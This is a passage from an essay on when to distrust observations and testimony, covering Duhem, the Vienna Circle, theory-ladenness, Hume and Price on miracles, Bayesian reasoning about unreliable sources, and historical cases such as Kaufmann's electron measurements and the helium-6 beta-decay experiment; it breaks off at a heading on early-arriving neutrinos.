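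An assumption introduced to save a theory deserves more trust if someone can test it separately. In the nineteenth century most physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through it and found none. To save the theory, George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink by just enough to hide the effect. This was a claim about real objects, and Morley and Dayton Miller later designed an experiment to test it.

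### Good sense

Duhem had already seen that logic does not force a thinker to give up a theory that an observation contradicts. He wrote that some opinions are "perfectly unreasonable" even though they contain no contradiction, and he called the ability to recognise them good sense.

Sometimes good sense favours the theory. Suppose a physicist with a sensitive apparatus finds that a falling body's acceleration varies slightly, although the law of free fall requires it to be constant. The physicist could scrap the law and rebuild mechanics, but will almost certainly attribute the variation to air resistance and add a correction. As Duhem explains, this keeps a system that accounts for a great many experiments, and such corrections have often worked before.

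The same habit can protect a false principle. For thousands of years people believed that light always travels in straight lines through a uniform medium. Carpenters and surveyors even used light as their standard of straightness. When Francesco Grimaldi observed light spreading slightly at the edges of obstacles, physicists attributed the effect to some source of error. Optics made remarkable progress once they gave up the principle instead.

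Duhem could not say exactly when a scientist should stop defending a theory that an observation contradicts, but he thought it could become obvious. Newton had taken light to be a stream of tiny projectiles, and his theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the theory for years against Augustin Fresnel's wave theory, adding one supplementary hypothesis after another. Then Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found that light travels more slowly in water. Biot could have kept the theory by changing some assumption about how water acts on the projectiles, but he gave it up. Duhem thought that holding out any longer would have shown a lack of good sense.

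Good sense is a vague guide, and Duhem admitted that different people feel its force at different times, so both sides in a dispute may sincerely claim it. He advised scientists to beware of vanity, which makes them too gentle with their own theories and too harsh with other people's. Probability theory can make part of the judgement more exact by accounting for how probable the theory and each assumption were before the observation.

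### May a scientist strike out an observation report?

In the early 1930s the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to base all knowledge on experience, argued about whether observation reports deserve special protection. They called these reports protocol sentences. Rudolf Carnap had written that protocol sentences need no verification.

The sociologist Otto Neurath, in *Protocol Sentences* (1932), disagreed. He thought a proper report has to name the observer. In his example of a complete report, Otto records at 3:17 that he said to himself at 3:16 that he had perceived a table in the room at 3:15. An error can enter at each layer. Otto might, for instance, have told himself that he saw a bird but written "table" for fun. Neurath then imagined a scholar called Kalon who can write with both hands at once. With his left hand Kalon writes that he saw only a table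 in the room, and with his right hand that he saw only a bird. A scientist has to discard at least one of these reports and perhaps both.

Neurath thought that if a scientist may discard a report because it contradicts another report, she may also discard one because it contradicts well-established laws. He compared science to a sorting machine whose gears are the laws and reports accepted so far. Someone throws in a new report, and a bell rings if it leads to a contradiction. The operator must then either replace the report or rebuild the machine. Neurath thought it made no difference whose report it was. People cling to their own observations more than to other people's, but he called this a historical accident and said he might well discard one of his own reports in favour of someone else's.

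In *Über Protokollsätze* (1932), Carnap accepted Neurath's procedure as a legitimate option. Moritz Schlick, who led the Circle, did not. In *The Foundation of Knowledge* (1934), Schlick agreed that a written report can be false, since the observer may have lied or hallucinated, or the printer may have made a mistake. But he argued that if statements only have to agree with one another, a carefully written fairy tale is as true as a chemistry textbook. Its author could set it on a distant star to avoid contradicting astronomers, or could equally well demand that they change their reports to fit the story. Any set of conflicting statements can be made consistent in many ways, depending on which ones are kept.

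Schlick also considered the rule that scientists should change as few statements as possible. The rule does not help until they have decided which statements to count. They need to leave out jokes and lies, which they can recognise only by asking where a statement came from. He concluded that a statement's origin determines how far scientists should trust it.

Schlick was right that consistency is not enough to justify accepting a sentence. In practice, Neurath started from reports people had made after looking at something, but his sorting machine would have accepted any sentence that did not contradict the others. The machine did not include a check on how a report was produced, such as the one Chadwick made on Pettersson's assistants.

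Schlick then looked for observations that could not be wrong. His example was a traveller who stands in front of a cathedral and compares its spires with a guidebook's description. According to *Hidden Agendas*, which recounts the quarrel, Schlick thought that the traveller's affirmation of what he sees is certain when he makes it but becomes one more hypothesis immediately afterwards. Observations that are certain only for a moment cannot support much, but the traveller's count does not have to be certain to be useful. Even if he miscounts the spires, he can have much better evidence than someone who made the number up.

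In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Karl Popper argued that scientists decide which observation reports to accept and can later revise that decision. These reports, which he called basic statements, say that an observable event is happening at a particular place and time. If anyone doubts one, scientists can test it by deriving further basic statements from it, stopping when they reach statements they all accept. Popper compared this to a jury's verdict, which settles a question of fact for the time being, though a later court may overturn it.

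Schlick, who knew of Popper's view through Carnap's article, complained that it made the choice of reports a matter of convenience. Popper had a partial answer, because he thought scientists needed rules for deleting reports and faulted Neurath for giving none. Under Popper's rules, for instance, one stray report does not refute a theory, but a reproducible effect does. His difficulty was that he allowed experience to motivate the decision to accept a report but not to justify it. Yet a jury's verdict deserves respect because the jurors have heard the evidence, and scientists trust an observer for much the same reason.

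### Does belief change what people see?

Reports would be a poor check on theories if observers saw only what their theories led them to expect. Norton (2025), in *The Terminal Obsession*, traces the term "theory-laden" to the philosopher N. R. Hanson, who asked in 1958 whether Kepler and Tycho Brahe would see the same thing at dawn. Kepler was a Copernican, while Tycho believed that the Sun moves round the Earth. Norton answers that the same light would reach their eyes but they would think about it differently. According to Norton, the question seems deep only because "see" can refer either to the light reaching their eyes or to what they think about it.

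Some experiments suggest a stronger effect. The psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people trick playing cards, such as a black four of hearts, and many reported a normal red one. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn took this as evidence that scientists with different theories literally see different things. But after repeated exposures the subjects said something looked wrong, and they eventually described the cards correctly, so their expectations had only delayed the right answer.

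In 1984 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception is largely closed to what the perceiver believes. He pointed to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length end in fins. The line whose fins open outwards looks longer than the one whose fins fold back over it. Someone who measures the lines learns that they are equal, but one still looks longer. If beliefs shaped perception as freely as Kuhn suggested, learning that the lines are equal should make them look equal.

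Paul Churchland replied in 1988 that Fodor had considered only newly acquired beliefs, and that years of training may change perception even if such beliefs do not. People who wear lenses that turn the visual field upside down are helpless at first, but within a week or two they can move about almost normally. Churchland added that the Müller-Lyer illusion shows that the visual system makes assumptions, since nothing would lead a system without any to misjudge the lengths of the lines.

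Fodor's and Churchland's arguments are compatible. Fodor's matters more to a scientist testing a new theory, because it suggests that merely believing the theory will not change where the pointer appears to be on the dial. Churchland's matters more for assumptions that a whole profession learned in training and may no longer notice.

Susanna Siegel asked in 2012 how good an experience is as evidence if a prior belief shaped it. In her example, Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry with her. The belief makes his face look angry to her when they meet, and she takes his expression as confirmation. Siegel compared this to gossip. If Jill tells Jack a rumour, and Jack forgets who told him and repeats it to her, she has not gained a second source.

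Jill may be blameless, since she cannot tell that her belief is affecting what she sees. But if Jack's face would have looked equally angry to her whether or not he was angry, the likelihood ratio is 1 and she has learned nothing about whether he is. The influence of belief can also make observations better evidence. A radiologist's training, for example, makes tumours and healthy tissue on an X-ray look more different from each other to her.

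### Can rival theorists describe the same result?

Theory can also affect the meaning of a report. Feyerabend argued that "mass" has different meanings in Newton's and Einstein's physics, and that the same holds for every term in an observation report. If he is right, supporters of two sufficiently different theories would share no observation statements, and no experiment could decide between them.

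Norton replies that they can go back to an earlier stage of the observation and describe it in words that take neither side. In 1851 Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed of light in flowing water and found:

**speed in flowing water = c/n + v(1 − 1/n²)**

Here c is the speed of light in empty space, v is the speed of the water, and n is the water's refractive index, which is how many times faster light travels in empty space than in still water. For water n is about 1.33, so the light gains a little under half of the water's speed. Fizeau thought that the water was partly dragging the ether along. Einstein's theory of relativity does not need the ether, but its rule for combining speeds gives (c/n + v)/(1 + v/(cn)), which is almost exactly the same speed when the water moves much more slowly than light. Fizeau had found n from the bending of light, v from the volume of water delivered in a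 given time, and the speed of light from the shift of a pattern of bright and dark fringes. He did not have to assume that the ether existed to make any of these measurements, so Einstein could use the result unchanged.

Agreeing on a description also lets people disagree about whether it is true. In 1926 Miller repeated the Michelson–Morley experiment and announced that he had detected the ether. Both sides could describe his result as a shift in the fringes that depended on the time of day, and both agreed that such a shift, if genuine, would count against relativity. Einstein suspected that temperature differences across the apparatus had caused the shift. He doubted an observation that contradicted his theory, but he named a specific fault that others could look for.

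Norton's method needs good records. If Miller had written only "ether detected" in his notebook, nobody could have reexamined the interference fringes. The method also doesn't remove theory altogether, since even a statement about a refractive index uses some optics. But the statement only has to be neutral between the theories under test.

### Instruments that depend on theory

Duhem wrote that a physicist cannot leave theory outside the laboratory door, because without it she could not adjust an instrument or interpret a reading. A physiologist using a thermometer also relies on theory, but she borrows it from physics. If a reading contradicts her theory of fever, she cannot easily blame the theory of heat, which has strong support from engines and chemical reactions unrelated to fever. The conflict is then between her theory of fever and an assumption she accepted on independent grounds,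 and her theory is usually the weaker. Galileo had no such independently supported theory for his telescope in 1610.

Repeating an observation does not provide this independence. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists repeatedly saw small pouches, which they called mesosomes, in the membranes of certain bacteria. According to Schindler's *Theory-laden experimentation*, they decided in the mid-1970s that their methods of preserving the cells had created the pouches. Observing more cells prepared in the same way would only have shown them more pouches.

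Sometimes the theory under test also influences which readings scientists trust. Schindler describes how researchers search hard for a fault when they get an unwelcome result, but stop checking when the result agrees with the theory. He thinks a theory that already has independent support may reasonably guide the search. But it must not determine what the search finds, and an error in a welcome result may still go unnoticed.

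A test that assumes part of a theory may still be able to refute that theory, as long as the assumption doesn't guarantee the result. Millikan designed his oil-drop experiment on the assumption that electric charge comes in units of a fixed size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his measurements could still have shown that there was no such unit.

LIGO, a pair of American detectors for gravitational waves, is a harder case. Physicists use models based on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, to pick out the faint signal of two colliding black holes and to estimate properties such as their masses. They would be reasoning in a circle if they took a good fit as proof that the models were right. So they subtract the predicted signal from the data and check whether what remains looks like ordinary noise. They also estimate the black holes' properties separately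 from the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal. A disagreement between the two estimates would have been evidence against general relativity, even though the physicists had used the theory to interpret the data.

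## How unlikely must a claim be before a report of it should be disbelieved?

When a prediction fails, an agent can logically blame the observation report, but logic alone doesn't determine how likely the report is to be false. In *Of Miracles* (1748), David Hume held that testimony cannot establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event. If someone told Hume that he had seen a dead man come back to life, Hume would ask whether it was more probable that the speaker was lying or mistaken, or that the dead man had risen. He would then reject whichever was the greater miracle.

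Hume defined a miracle as a violation of a law of nature, but his reasoning about reports of miracles applies to any improbable event. By Bayes' rule, a report multiplies the odds of the event by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the report if the event happened divided by the chance of the report if it did not. Someone who saw a dead man rise would almost certainly say so, which makes the first chance close to 1. The agent should then believe the report only if the event was more probable beforehand than a false report of it. Suppose the event has a prior probability of one in a million, and a witness would report it falsely one time in a thousand. After one report the odds are about 1 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.1%, so the agent should disbelieve the report.

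Most people find it hard to disbelieve an unlikely report when the witness seems reliable. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, credits Hume with noticing what psychologists now call the base rate fallacy, which is trusting an individual report and forgetting how rare the reported event is.

### Price's lottery

Richard Price, who had published Thomas Bayes's work on probability after Bayes died, attacked Hume's rule in 1767. He pointed out that people rightly believe reports of very improbable events every day. Any particular number is extremely unlikely to win a lottery, yet people believe an ordinary report that it did. Newspapers mostly print uncommon events, such as a woman giving birth to triplets or a man reaching his hundredth year. Price imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three and prints nine such stories. A reader who rejected them all, because false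 reports are more common than such events, would reject six true stories.

The philosopher of science John Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), works through the lottery using an analysis by the French mathematician Laplace. Suppose there are 1,000 tickets, and a witness who names the wrong winner one time in ten reports that number 79 has won. The chance that 79 wins and she says so is 1/1,000 × 0.9, or 0.0009. If another number wins and she makes a mistake, she could name any of 999 wrong numbers. Assuming she has no favourites, the chance that she wrongly names 79 is 999/1,000 × 0.1 × 1/999, or 0.0001. The true report is nine times as probable as the false one, so the agent should be 90% confident that 79 won. With a million tickets the answer would still be 90%, because the chance of a false report naming 79 would shrink in the same proportion as the chance of 79 winning.

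Price was wrong to think this held for all honest testimony. He claimed that a witness who is wrong one time in ten makes any event she reports 90% probable, even the drawing of the only black ball from a heap with 99 white ones. In 1,000 draws, the black ball should come up ten times, and the witness will report it correctly nine times. A white ball should come up 990 times, and she will mistake it for the black one 99 times. Only 9 of her 108 reports of a black ball are true, about 8%. The lottery is different because a mistaken witness there could name any of 999 numbers, whereas every mistake about a white ball produces the same false report.

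Price saw that a witness's motives matter. If a man says that the lottery produced his own age, the day of the month and the year together, his friends will doubt him. Those numbers are as likely as any others, but he may have invented the story because it is striking. Laplace considered a witness who had a motive to announce 79. If she names 79 whenever she gets the result wrong, the chance of a false report of 79 rises from 0.0001 to about 0.1, and her report of 79 is less than 1% likely to be true.

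Whether a miracle is more like the lottery or the heap of balls depends on the details, as Earman says of a report that a man walked across a lake. If the witness was looking at an empty lake, her mistake resembles seeing a white ball as black. But if she saw a man held up by thin wires and a balloon, the agent must also ask how often people arrange such tricks.

### What is left of Hume's maxim

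Earman argues that Hume alternated between a claim that nobody denied and a claim that is false. The first is Hume's maxim, which on Earman's reading means that people should believe a miracle only if the testimony makes it more probable than not. George Campbell, a contemporary critic of Hume, called the maxim a most certain truth and the least significant one anybody ever announced so solemnly. The false claim appeared in editions of the essay before 1768, where Hume wrote that no testimony for a miracle could possibly amount even to a probability. From 1768 he said only that none ever had.

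Millican thinks Hume meant something more useful than Campbell allowed. On his reading, Hume wanted to weigh the usual strength of a kind of testimony against the improbability of the event. But Millican accepts that the original maxim fails, because the lottery shows that the same witness can be believable about one improbable event and unbelievable about another. In one of his examples, a draw with four possible results, the maxim is off by a factor of three because a false report could name any of three wrong results. He proposes instead that for testimony to make an improbable event more likely than not, the probability of a report of that particular event, given that it did not happen, must be lower than the probability of the event itself. This follows from Bayes' rule as long as the probability of the event is lower than the probability that it would go unreported if it happened.

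We cannot use the revised maxim to dismiss miracles in general, because someone has to find out how often people falsely report each kind. Hume provided some of this evidence in the second half of his essay, where he noted that people enjoy tales of wonder, that believers may lie for a holy cause, and that investigators had exposed many forged miracles. Earman nearly agrees with him on this point. He doubts that people at a faith-healing meeting are in any state to report accurately what happens, though he regards this as a personal opinion that needs investigation.

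Hume sometimes rejected reports without such evidence. Many people had reported cures at the tomb of the Abbé Pâris in Paris, and Hume granted that respectable witnesses had testified before honest judges and that hostile Jesuits had failed to refute them. He considered the "absolute impossibility" of the events refutation enough. His maxim required him to estimate how likely false reports were, and he could have done so by asking how often sick people recover unexpectedly, or how much pressure the witnesses were under.

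The prior is also open to dispute. Christians agree with Hume that dead people stay dead in the ordinary course of nature, but say God made an exception for Jesus. Millican points out that counting ordinary deaths does not settle how probable one is. He thinks the long record of miracle claims that failed whenever anyone could check them is better evidence against such an exception.

### Several witnesses

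Hume allowed that enough witnesses could establish an astonishing event if it had nothing to do with religion. He imagined that authors in every language described eight days of total darkness over the whole Earth in January 1600, and that travellers from every country brought back the same story. He said philosophers should then accept the darkness as certain and look for its cause.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose again that an event has a prior probability of one in a million and that each witness would report it falsely one time in a thousand. Suppose also that the witnesses would always report the event if it happened, and that one witness's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Each report then multiplies the odds by 1,000. The first raises the probability to only 0.1%, so an agent is right to disbelieve it, but the second raises it to 50% and the third to 99.9%.

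The mathematician Charles Babbage used this reasoning against Hume in 1838. He argued that however improbable a miracle is, enough independent witnesses would establish it, provided that each tells the truth more often than not. Earman shows that even less reliable witnesses would be enough, as long as each is more likely to report the event when it happens than when it does not. Suppose each witness would report a miracle 90% of the time if it happened and 60% of the time if it did not. Each report would then multiply the odds that it happened by 1.5, and 35 reports would make a one-in-a-million event more probable than not.

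When independent witnesses agree on something odd, its oddness can count in its favour. Suppose two people who are each wrong one time in ten report the result of a coin toss, and both say heads. The odds that they are right are 81 to 1. If they both say that ticket 79 won a lottery with 1,000 tickets, the odds are about 81,000 to 1, because two people who were guessing would hardly ever pick the same wrong number. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's book *Bayesian Epistemology*, calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. The reasoning fails if the witnesses have talked to each other.

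### When the readings share a fault

Few witnesses or instruments are completely independent. They may share a fault that corrupts several readings at once, so that their agreement proves little. Suppose the agent takes every reading with the same instrument, and there is a one in ten thousand chance that a fault makes it report the event every time, whether or not the event happened. Everything else is as before.

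| Number of positive readings | Probability of the event if errors are independent | Probability of the event with a possible common fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.98% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.99% |

Repetition soon rules out a run of separate accidents, but it cannot rule out the fault, which would produce exactly the same readings as the event. The fault was a hundred times as probable as the event before the agent took any readings, and it still is after a thousand, so the probability of the event never rises above about 1%. A physicist with thousands of readings from one apparatus may face this problem, as happened in 2011 when measurements seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light.

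If a different kind of instrument does not share the fault and reports the event falsely one time in a thousand, a single positive reading from it raises the probability of the event from 1% to about 91%. This is why the telescopes that the Jesuits had obtained without Galileo's help mattered so much in 1610. The agent can also inspect the original instrument for the fault. If the inspection reduces the chance of a fault to one in ten million, the agent's existing readings make the event about 91% probable.

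Witnesses can also share a fault. Hume imagined that all the historians of England agreed that Queen Elizabeth died in January 1600, lay buried for a month, and then returned to rule for three more years. He would not have believed it even if her physicians, the whole court and Parliament had vouched for her death. Members of one court can conspire, whereas the travellers who reported the darkness came from all over the world. Earman likewise rejects stories of abduction by aliens, however many people tell them, because the tellers have seen the same television programmes. He adds that human brains may be prone to such experiences, in which case even people who had never heard of aliens could make the same mistake.

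### A source of unknown reliability

So far the agent has known how often the source is wrong, but usually it has to judge the claim and the source together. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) studies a simple model in which an instrument is either perfectly reliable or no better than a random guess, and the agent does not know which.

Suppose the agent thinks a source is reliable with probability 0.8 and otherwise guesses yes or no at even odds. The source says yes to a claim that the agent considers 1% probable. In 1,000 cases like this, the claim is true in 10. The source is reliable in 8 of those and says yes each time, and it guesses in the other 2 and says yes once. The claim is false in 990 cases. The source is reliable in 792 of those and always says no, but in the other 198 it guesses and says yes 99 times. It therefore says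 yes in 108 cases altogether:

- The claim is true in 9 of them, so its probability rises from 1% to about 8%.
- The source is reliable in 8 of them, so trust in it falls from 80% to about 7%.

The agent has good reason to lower its trust, since a source that says something very improbable has probably guessed. But this reasoning depends on the prior. If the agent put the claim at 1% by mistake and the source was reliable, the agent now distrusts a reliable source because it told the truth. The agent will then also learn less from that source about other subjects. Suppose the source next says yes to an unrelated claim to which the agent gives a 50% chance. With trust at 80%, the agent would have become 90% confident of the claim. With trust at 7%, it becomes only 54% confident.

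Further readings from the same source can repair some of the damage. Bovens and Hartmann prove that in their model a second positive report from one instrument always adds support for the hypothesis. In the example, a second yes raises the probability of the improbable claim to 15%, and ten in a row raise it to 98%, because a source that was guessing would probably have given at least one no. Two independent sources of the same quality raise it more at first, to 45% with one yes each.

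These figures assume that an unreliable source makes a fresh guess each time. Claveau criticises this assumption in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. A broken gauge is often stuck, and a prejudiced witness gives the same answer every time. If the unreliable source in the example always says yes, the first report raises the claim's probability to only about 5%, and further reports don't raise it any higher. An agent that hears the same answer ten times therefore has to consider whether an unreliable source would have given different answers.

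Testing a source on questions that the agent can settle in some other way is safer, because the test doesn't depend on the agent's doubtful opinion about the original claim. Bovens and Hartmann list this strategy as calibration against more reliable instruments. If trust has fallen to 7%, ten correct answers to such yes-or-no questions raise it to about 99%, since a guesser would get all ten right less than once in a thousand times.

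### How the same evidence can drive people apart

Two people who trust a source equally at first can both reason correctly from its reports and still end up with opposite views of it. Suppose Ann thinks a claim is 1% probable and Ben thinks it is 50% probable. Both think there is an 80% chance that the source always tells the truth and a 20% chance that it always says the opposite. The source says the claim is true. Ben still thinks the source is 80% likely to be honest, because he thought an honest source and a liar were equally likely to say this. Ann now thinks it is only 4% likely to be honest. If the source then says that a second claim is true, and both had thought that claim 50% probable, Ben becomes 80% confident that it is true and Ann becomes 96% confident that it is false.

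Psychologists have often considered it irrational for people to disagree more after seeing the same evidence. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Afterwards each side was more confident of its original view. But Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that people who follow Bayes' rule perfectly could do the same.

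In their example, Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree with her. Bob is 80% confident that it does not, and he too thinks that most experts probably disagree with him. Alice and Bob agree that 90% of studies support the truth when the experts are right, but that when the experts are wrong, their bias makes studies equally likely to support either side.

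Alice and Bob then read one study against deterrence and one in favour. The chance of getting those two results is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, if the experts are wrong, but only 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, if they are right. So the mixed evidence suggests to both that the experts are wrong. Since each believes the experts disagree with them, each becomes more confident in their own view. Alice goes from 80% to about 88% confident that the death penalty deters crime, and Bob goes from 20% to about 12%.

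Alice's and Bob's beliefs could not have moved apart if they had disagreed only about deterrence and had agreed on how probable the studies were if it works and if it does not. Such a split requires a further question, such as whether the experts are right, that changes what the evidence means. Jern and colleagues also simulated situations of this kind with randomly chosen probabilities, and beliefs moved apart in roughly 5% to 12% of them. They argue that the result of the 1979 experiment alone cannot show that the people in it were irrational, but they do not claim that those people reasoned like Alice and Bob.

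Polarisation that people can predict is harder to defend. Under Bayes' rule, an agent's present confidence must equal the average of its possible later confidences, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, the source that either knows or guesses says yes in 108 cases out of 1,000, which raises confidence in the claim to about 8%, and no in the other 892, which lowers it to about 0.1%. The weighted average is still 1%. So if Alice could predict that reading more studies would strengthen her view, she should already hold it more strongly. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, argues that people often can make such predictions. Someone who moves to a town where almost everybody votes the same way may have a good idea of how her opinions will change. Dorst concludes that explanations like the one Jern and colleagues give cannot show that such polarisation is rational, but he thinks that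 it sometimes is, and that the standard Bayesian assumptions have to change.

### Why the prior should not be zero

An agent that gives a claim a prior probability of exactly zero can never learn that the claim is true, because its prior odds are also zero and multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio gives zero. Enough evidence can overcome a very small prior. If the agent starts at one in a hundred billion billion, seven independent witnesses who are each wrong one time in a thousand would make the claim about 91% probable.

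A zero prior also distorts the agent's judgement of its sources. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reliable instrument never reports a falsehood, so an agent that is certain a claim is false must become certain, after a single report that the claim is true, that the instrument is unreliable. The agent then gives zero probability to the instrument being reliable, and no later success can raise it.

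According to Earman, Hume's theory of evidence commits him to giving exceptions to a law zero probability, because it treats uniform past experience as full proof of the law. Price had objected to treating experience this way. Someone who has thrown an unfamiliar solid a million times and always seen the same face should strongly expect that face again, but he has not learned that the solid has no other faces.

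Price also recalled John Locke's story of a king of Siam who refused to believe that water becomes solid in cold countries. The king had seen only liquid water, but he had never seen water in a European winter. Hume discussed a similar case, an Indian prince who would not believe the first reports of frost, and thought the prince reasoned correctly in demanding very strong testimony. Earman replies that the prince must have seen steam turn into water and molten metal harden as they cooled, so he had some reason to think that water might harden too. In Earman's view, the prince should therefore have given the claim a small probability that travellers' reports could raise.

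## When have scientists been right to distrust a measurement, and when wrong?

A scientist with an unwelcome measurement rarely knows how often measurements of that kind are wrong, so she has to judge how much other evidence supports her theory and how likely the apparatus is to have an unnoticed fault. Physicists who distrusted a measurement of fast electrons in 1906, one of decaying helium in the 1950s and one of neutrinos in 2011 were right. Chemists who rejected the evidence for a strange crystal in the 1980s, and scholars who did not believe that stones fall from the sky, were wrong.

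### Kaufmann's electrons

Between 1901 and 1906 the German physicist Walter Kaufmann measured how an electron's mass changes with its speed. *Heuristics versus Norms* (Potters 2019) describes the apparatus. A speck of radium bromide in an evacuated flask sent fast electrons through a small opening onto a photographic plate. With no fields switched on, the electrons made a dot. A magnetic field stretched the dot into a line, because it bent electrons of different speeds by different amounts, and an electric field turned the line into a curve. Kaufmann calculated the ratio of charge to mass at each speed from the curve. Physicists took the charge to be constant, so they attributed any change in the ratio to the mass.

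The results were supposed to decide between rival theories of the electron. Max Abraham thought it was a rigid sphere. Lorentz thought it flattened as it moved. Einstein's theory of relativity, published in 1905, did not depend on the electron's shape, but it led to the same formula as Lorentz's for an electron pushed sideways:

**mass at speed v = mass at rest ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)**

Here c is the speed of light. At 90% of that speed, the formula makes the electron about 2.3 times as heavy as at rest, while Abraham's makes it about 1.8 times as heavy. At half that speed the two differ by only 3%, so Kaufmann needed very fast electrons. *Electromagnetic Models of the Electron and the Transition from Classical to Relativistic* (Janssen and Mecklenburg, 2004) explains that Abraham hoped to reduce all of physics to electromagnetism, whereas Lorentz wanted to explain why nobody could detect the Earth's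 motion through the ether.

Poincaré wrote in *On the dynamics of the electron* that Kaufmann's earlier data fitted all the proposed models of the electron equally well. Kaufmann therefore made a new and very careful series of measurements. He analysed it in three ways, and each time the Lorentz–Einstein formula fitted worst. He concluded that the attempt to base physics on the principle of relativity had failed.

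On 8 March 1906, Lorentz wrote to Poincaré that his hypothesis of flattened electrons contradicted Kaufmann's results, that he had to abandon it, and that he was "at the end of my Latin", meaning he did not know what to do next. Poincaré agreed that the results might threaten the entire theory, according to MathPages' *The End of My Latin*.

Einstein did not give way, though he admitted in a 1907 review article, quoted in The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, that the deviations from his formula were systematic and well outside Kaufmann's stated error. He wrote that either the experiment had a source of error nobody had yet considered or relativity was wrong, and that only more varied observations could decide. He granted that the data seemed to fit Abraham's theory and a similar one by Alfred Bucherer better than his own, but he thought both theories improbable because their assumptions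 about the moving electron had no support from any theory covering a wider range of phenomena.

That last argument is weaker than the rest. Relativity could be wrong even if Abraham and Bucherer were also wrong, and the breadth of a theory doesn't show that a flask was faulty. MathPages makes Einstein sound more certain than he was by combining the 1907 passage with a remark he published about forty years later on how impressive simple theories are.

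Max Planck looked for the fault by recalculating the deflections with a different method. He found, as Kaufmann had, that Abraham's theory came closer to the data, but not close enough for him to treat the remaining gap as unimportant, so he concluded that physicists needed more measurements. According to MathPages, he also noticed that Kaufmann's figure for the strength of the electric field implied that at least one group of electrons was travelling faster than light, which both theories ruled out. Planck then calculated the field each theory would need to fit each of Kaufmann's nine deflections. The nine values for the Lorentz–Einstein theory were nearly equal, as they should be if one field had acted on all the electrons, while those for Abraham's theory varied more.

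Planck and Einstein also proposed new experiments with cathode rays, which are slower electrons. Einstein sent his proposal to a journal in August 1906, more than a year before his review. Hentschel's *Einstein's Attitude Towards Experiments* portrays him as impatient for skilled observers to carry out the tests he had suggested, unlike the aloof theorist of legend.

Bucherer repeated the measurement in 1908 with a different arrangement of fields. He had proposed one of the rival theories and had trusted Kaufmann's results when he began. Bucherer (1908) wrote to Einstein that he was astonished to find the Lorentz–Einstein theory confirmed, and he called the proof irrefutable. Other physicists questioned it. According to The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, the first generally accepted data, which supported relativity, came almost a decade after the review. Physicists may have accepted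 even those data too readily, since Encyclopedia.pub reports that experiments of this kind could not really separate the theories until 1940. Better experiments ended the dispute, and Planck's suspicion about the field remained a plausible explanation of what had gone wrong.

When Lorentz wrote to Poincaré in March 1906, a careful experiment contradicted his theory, and he had no particular reason to doubt the result. Planck had not yet published his analysis of the data. Lorentz was therefore less hasty than he looks compared with Einstein, but he was wrong to treat one experimenter's result as final.

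### Feynman, Gell-Mann and the helium experiment

In the 1950s physicists were trying to find the mathematical form of the weak interaction, the force responsible for beta decay. In beta decay a nucleus emits an electron and a neutrino, a very light particle that hardly interacts with anything. Physicists had five basic forms to choose from, including the scalar, vector, axial vector and tensor forms. Each implies a different pattern in the directions of the electron and the neutrino.

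B. M. Rustad and S. L. Ruby measured this pattern in helium-6, a radioactive form of helium, and published their results in 1953 and 1955. They could not catch the neutrino, so they recorded the electron and the recoiling nucleus and inferred the neutrino's direction from those. In helium-6, the chance of finding an angle θ between the electron and the neutrino is proportional to:

**1 + a(v/c) cos θ**

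Here v is the electron's speed. The number a is +1/3 if the interaction is tensor and −1/3 if it is axial vector. Rustad and Ruby found a value close to +1/3, which seemed to establish that the interaction was tensor.

Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann nevertheless proposed a combination of vector and axial vector in *Theory of the Fermi Interaction* (1958). They wrote that the helium experiment and some less accurate ones were probably wrong. George Sudarshan and Robert Marshak had independently reached the same combination, and listed four experiments that conflicted with it.

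Their main reason was that this combination would let a single force explain every weak process then known. The decay of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, seemed to require vector and axial vector interactions. If beta decay required a tensor interaction, there had to be two different forces. With the new combination, the strength of the force measured in beta decay gave nearly the right lifetime for the muon, and that agreement did not depend on the helium experiment. In an interview decades later, Gell-Mann gave the same reasons, that the interaction was universal and its strengths came out right, though several experiments had to be wrong.

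Gell-Mann had already set out the idea in a short passage that he called the last stand of the universal interaction. He recalled explaining there which experiments would have to be wrong for the theory to hold. This exposed the theory to refutation, because anyone could repeat those experiments. In July 1958 he proposed a new one in *Test of the nature of the vector interaction in β decay*. If the theory was right, certain beta decays of light nuclei should show a small effect, which he called weak magnetism. Physicists could predict its size from the gamma rays that similar nuclei emit.

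Chien-Shiung Wu and Arthur Schwarzschild reexamined the apparatus of the helium experiment in 1958 and found that some of the helium had decayed in the passage leading out of the source chamber, which Rustad and Ruby had not properly allowed for. Later measurements gave a value very close to −1/3. Another contrary result had been the failure to find pions decaying into electrons, but physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, found such decays, also in 1958.

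Feynman and Gell-Mann took a real risk in rejecting the helium experiment. A 1953 review of the evidence had concluded, just as confidently, that the correct form of the beta-decay interaction was a mixture of scalar, tensor and pseudoscalar. Feynman and Gell-Mann had better reasons, because they had new muon data, but no one could know that the helium experiment was wrong until someone re-examined it.

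### The neutrinos that arrived early

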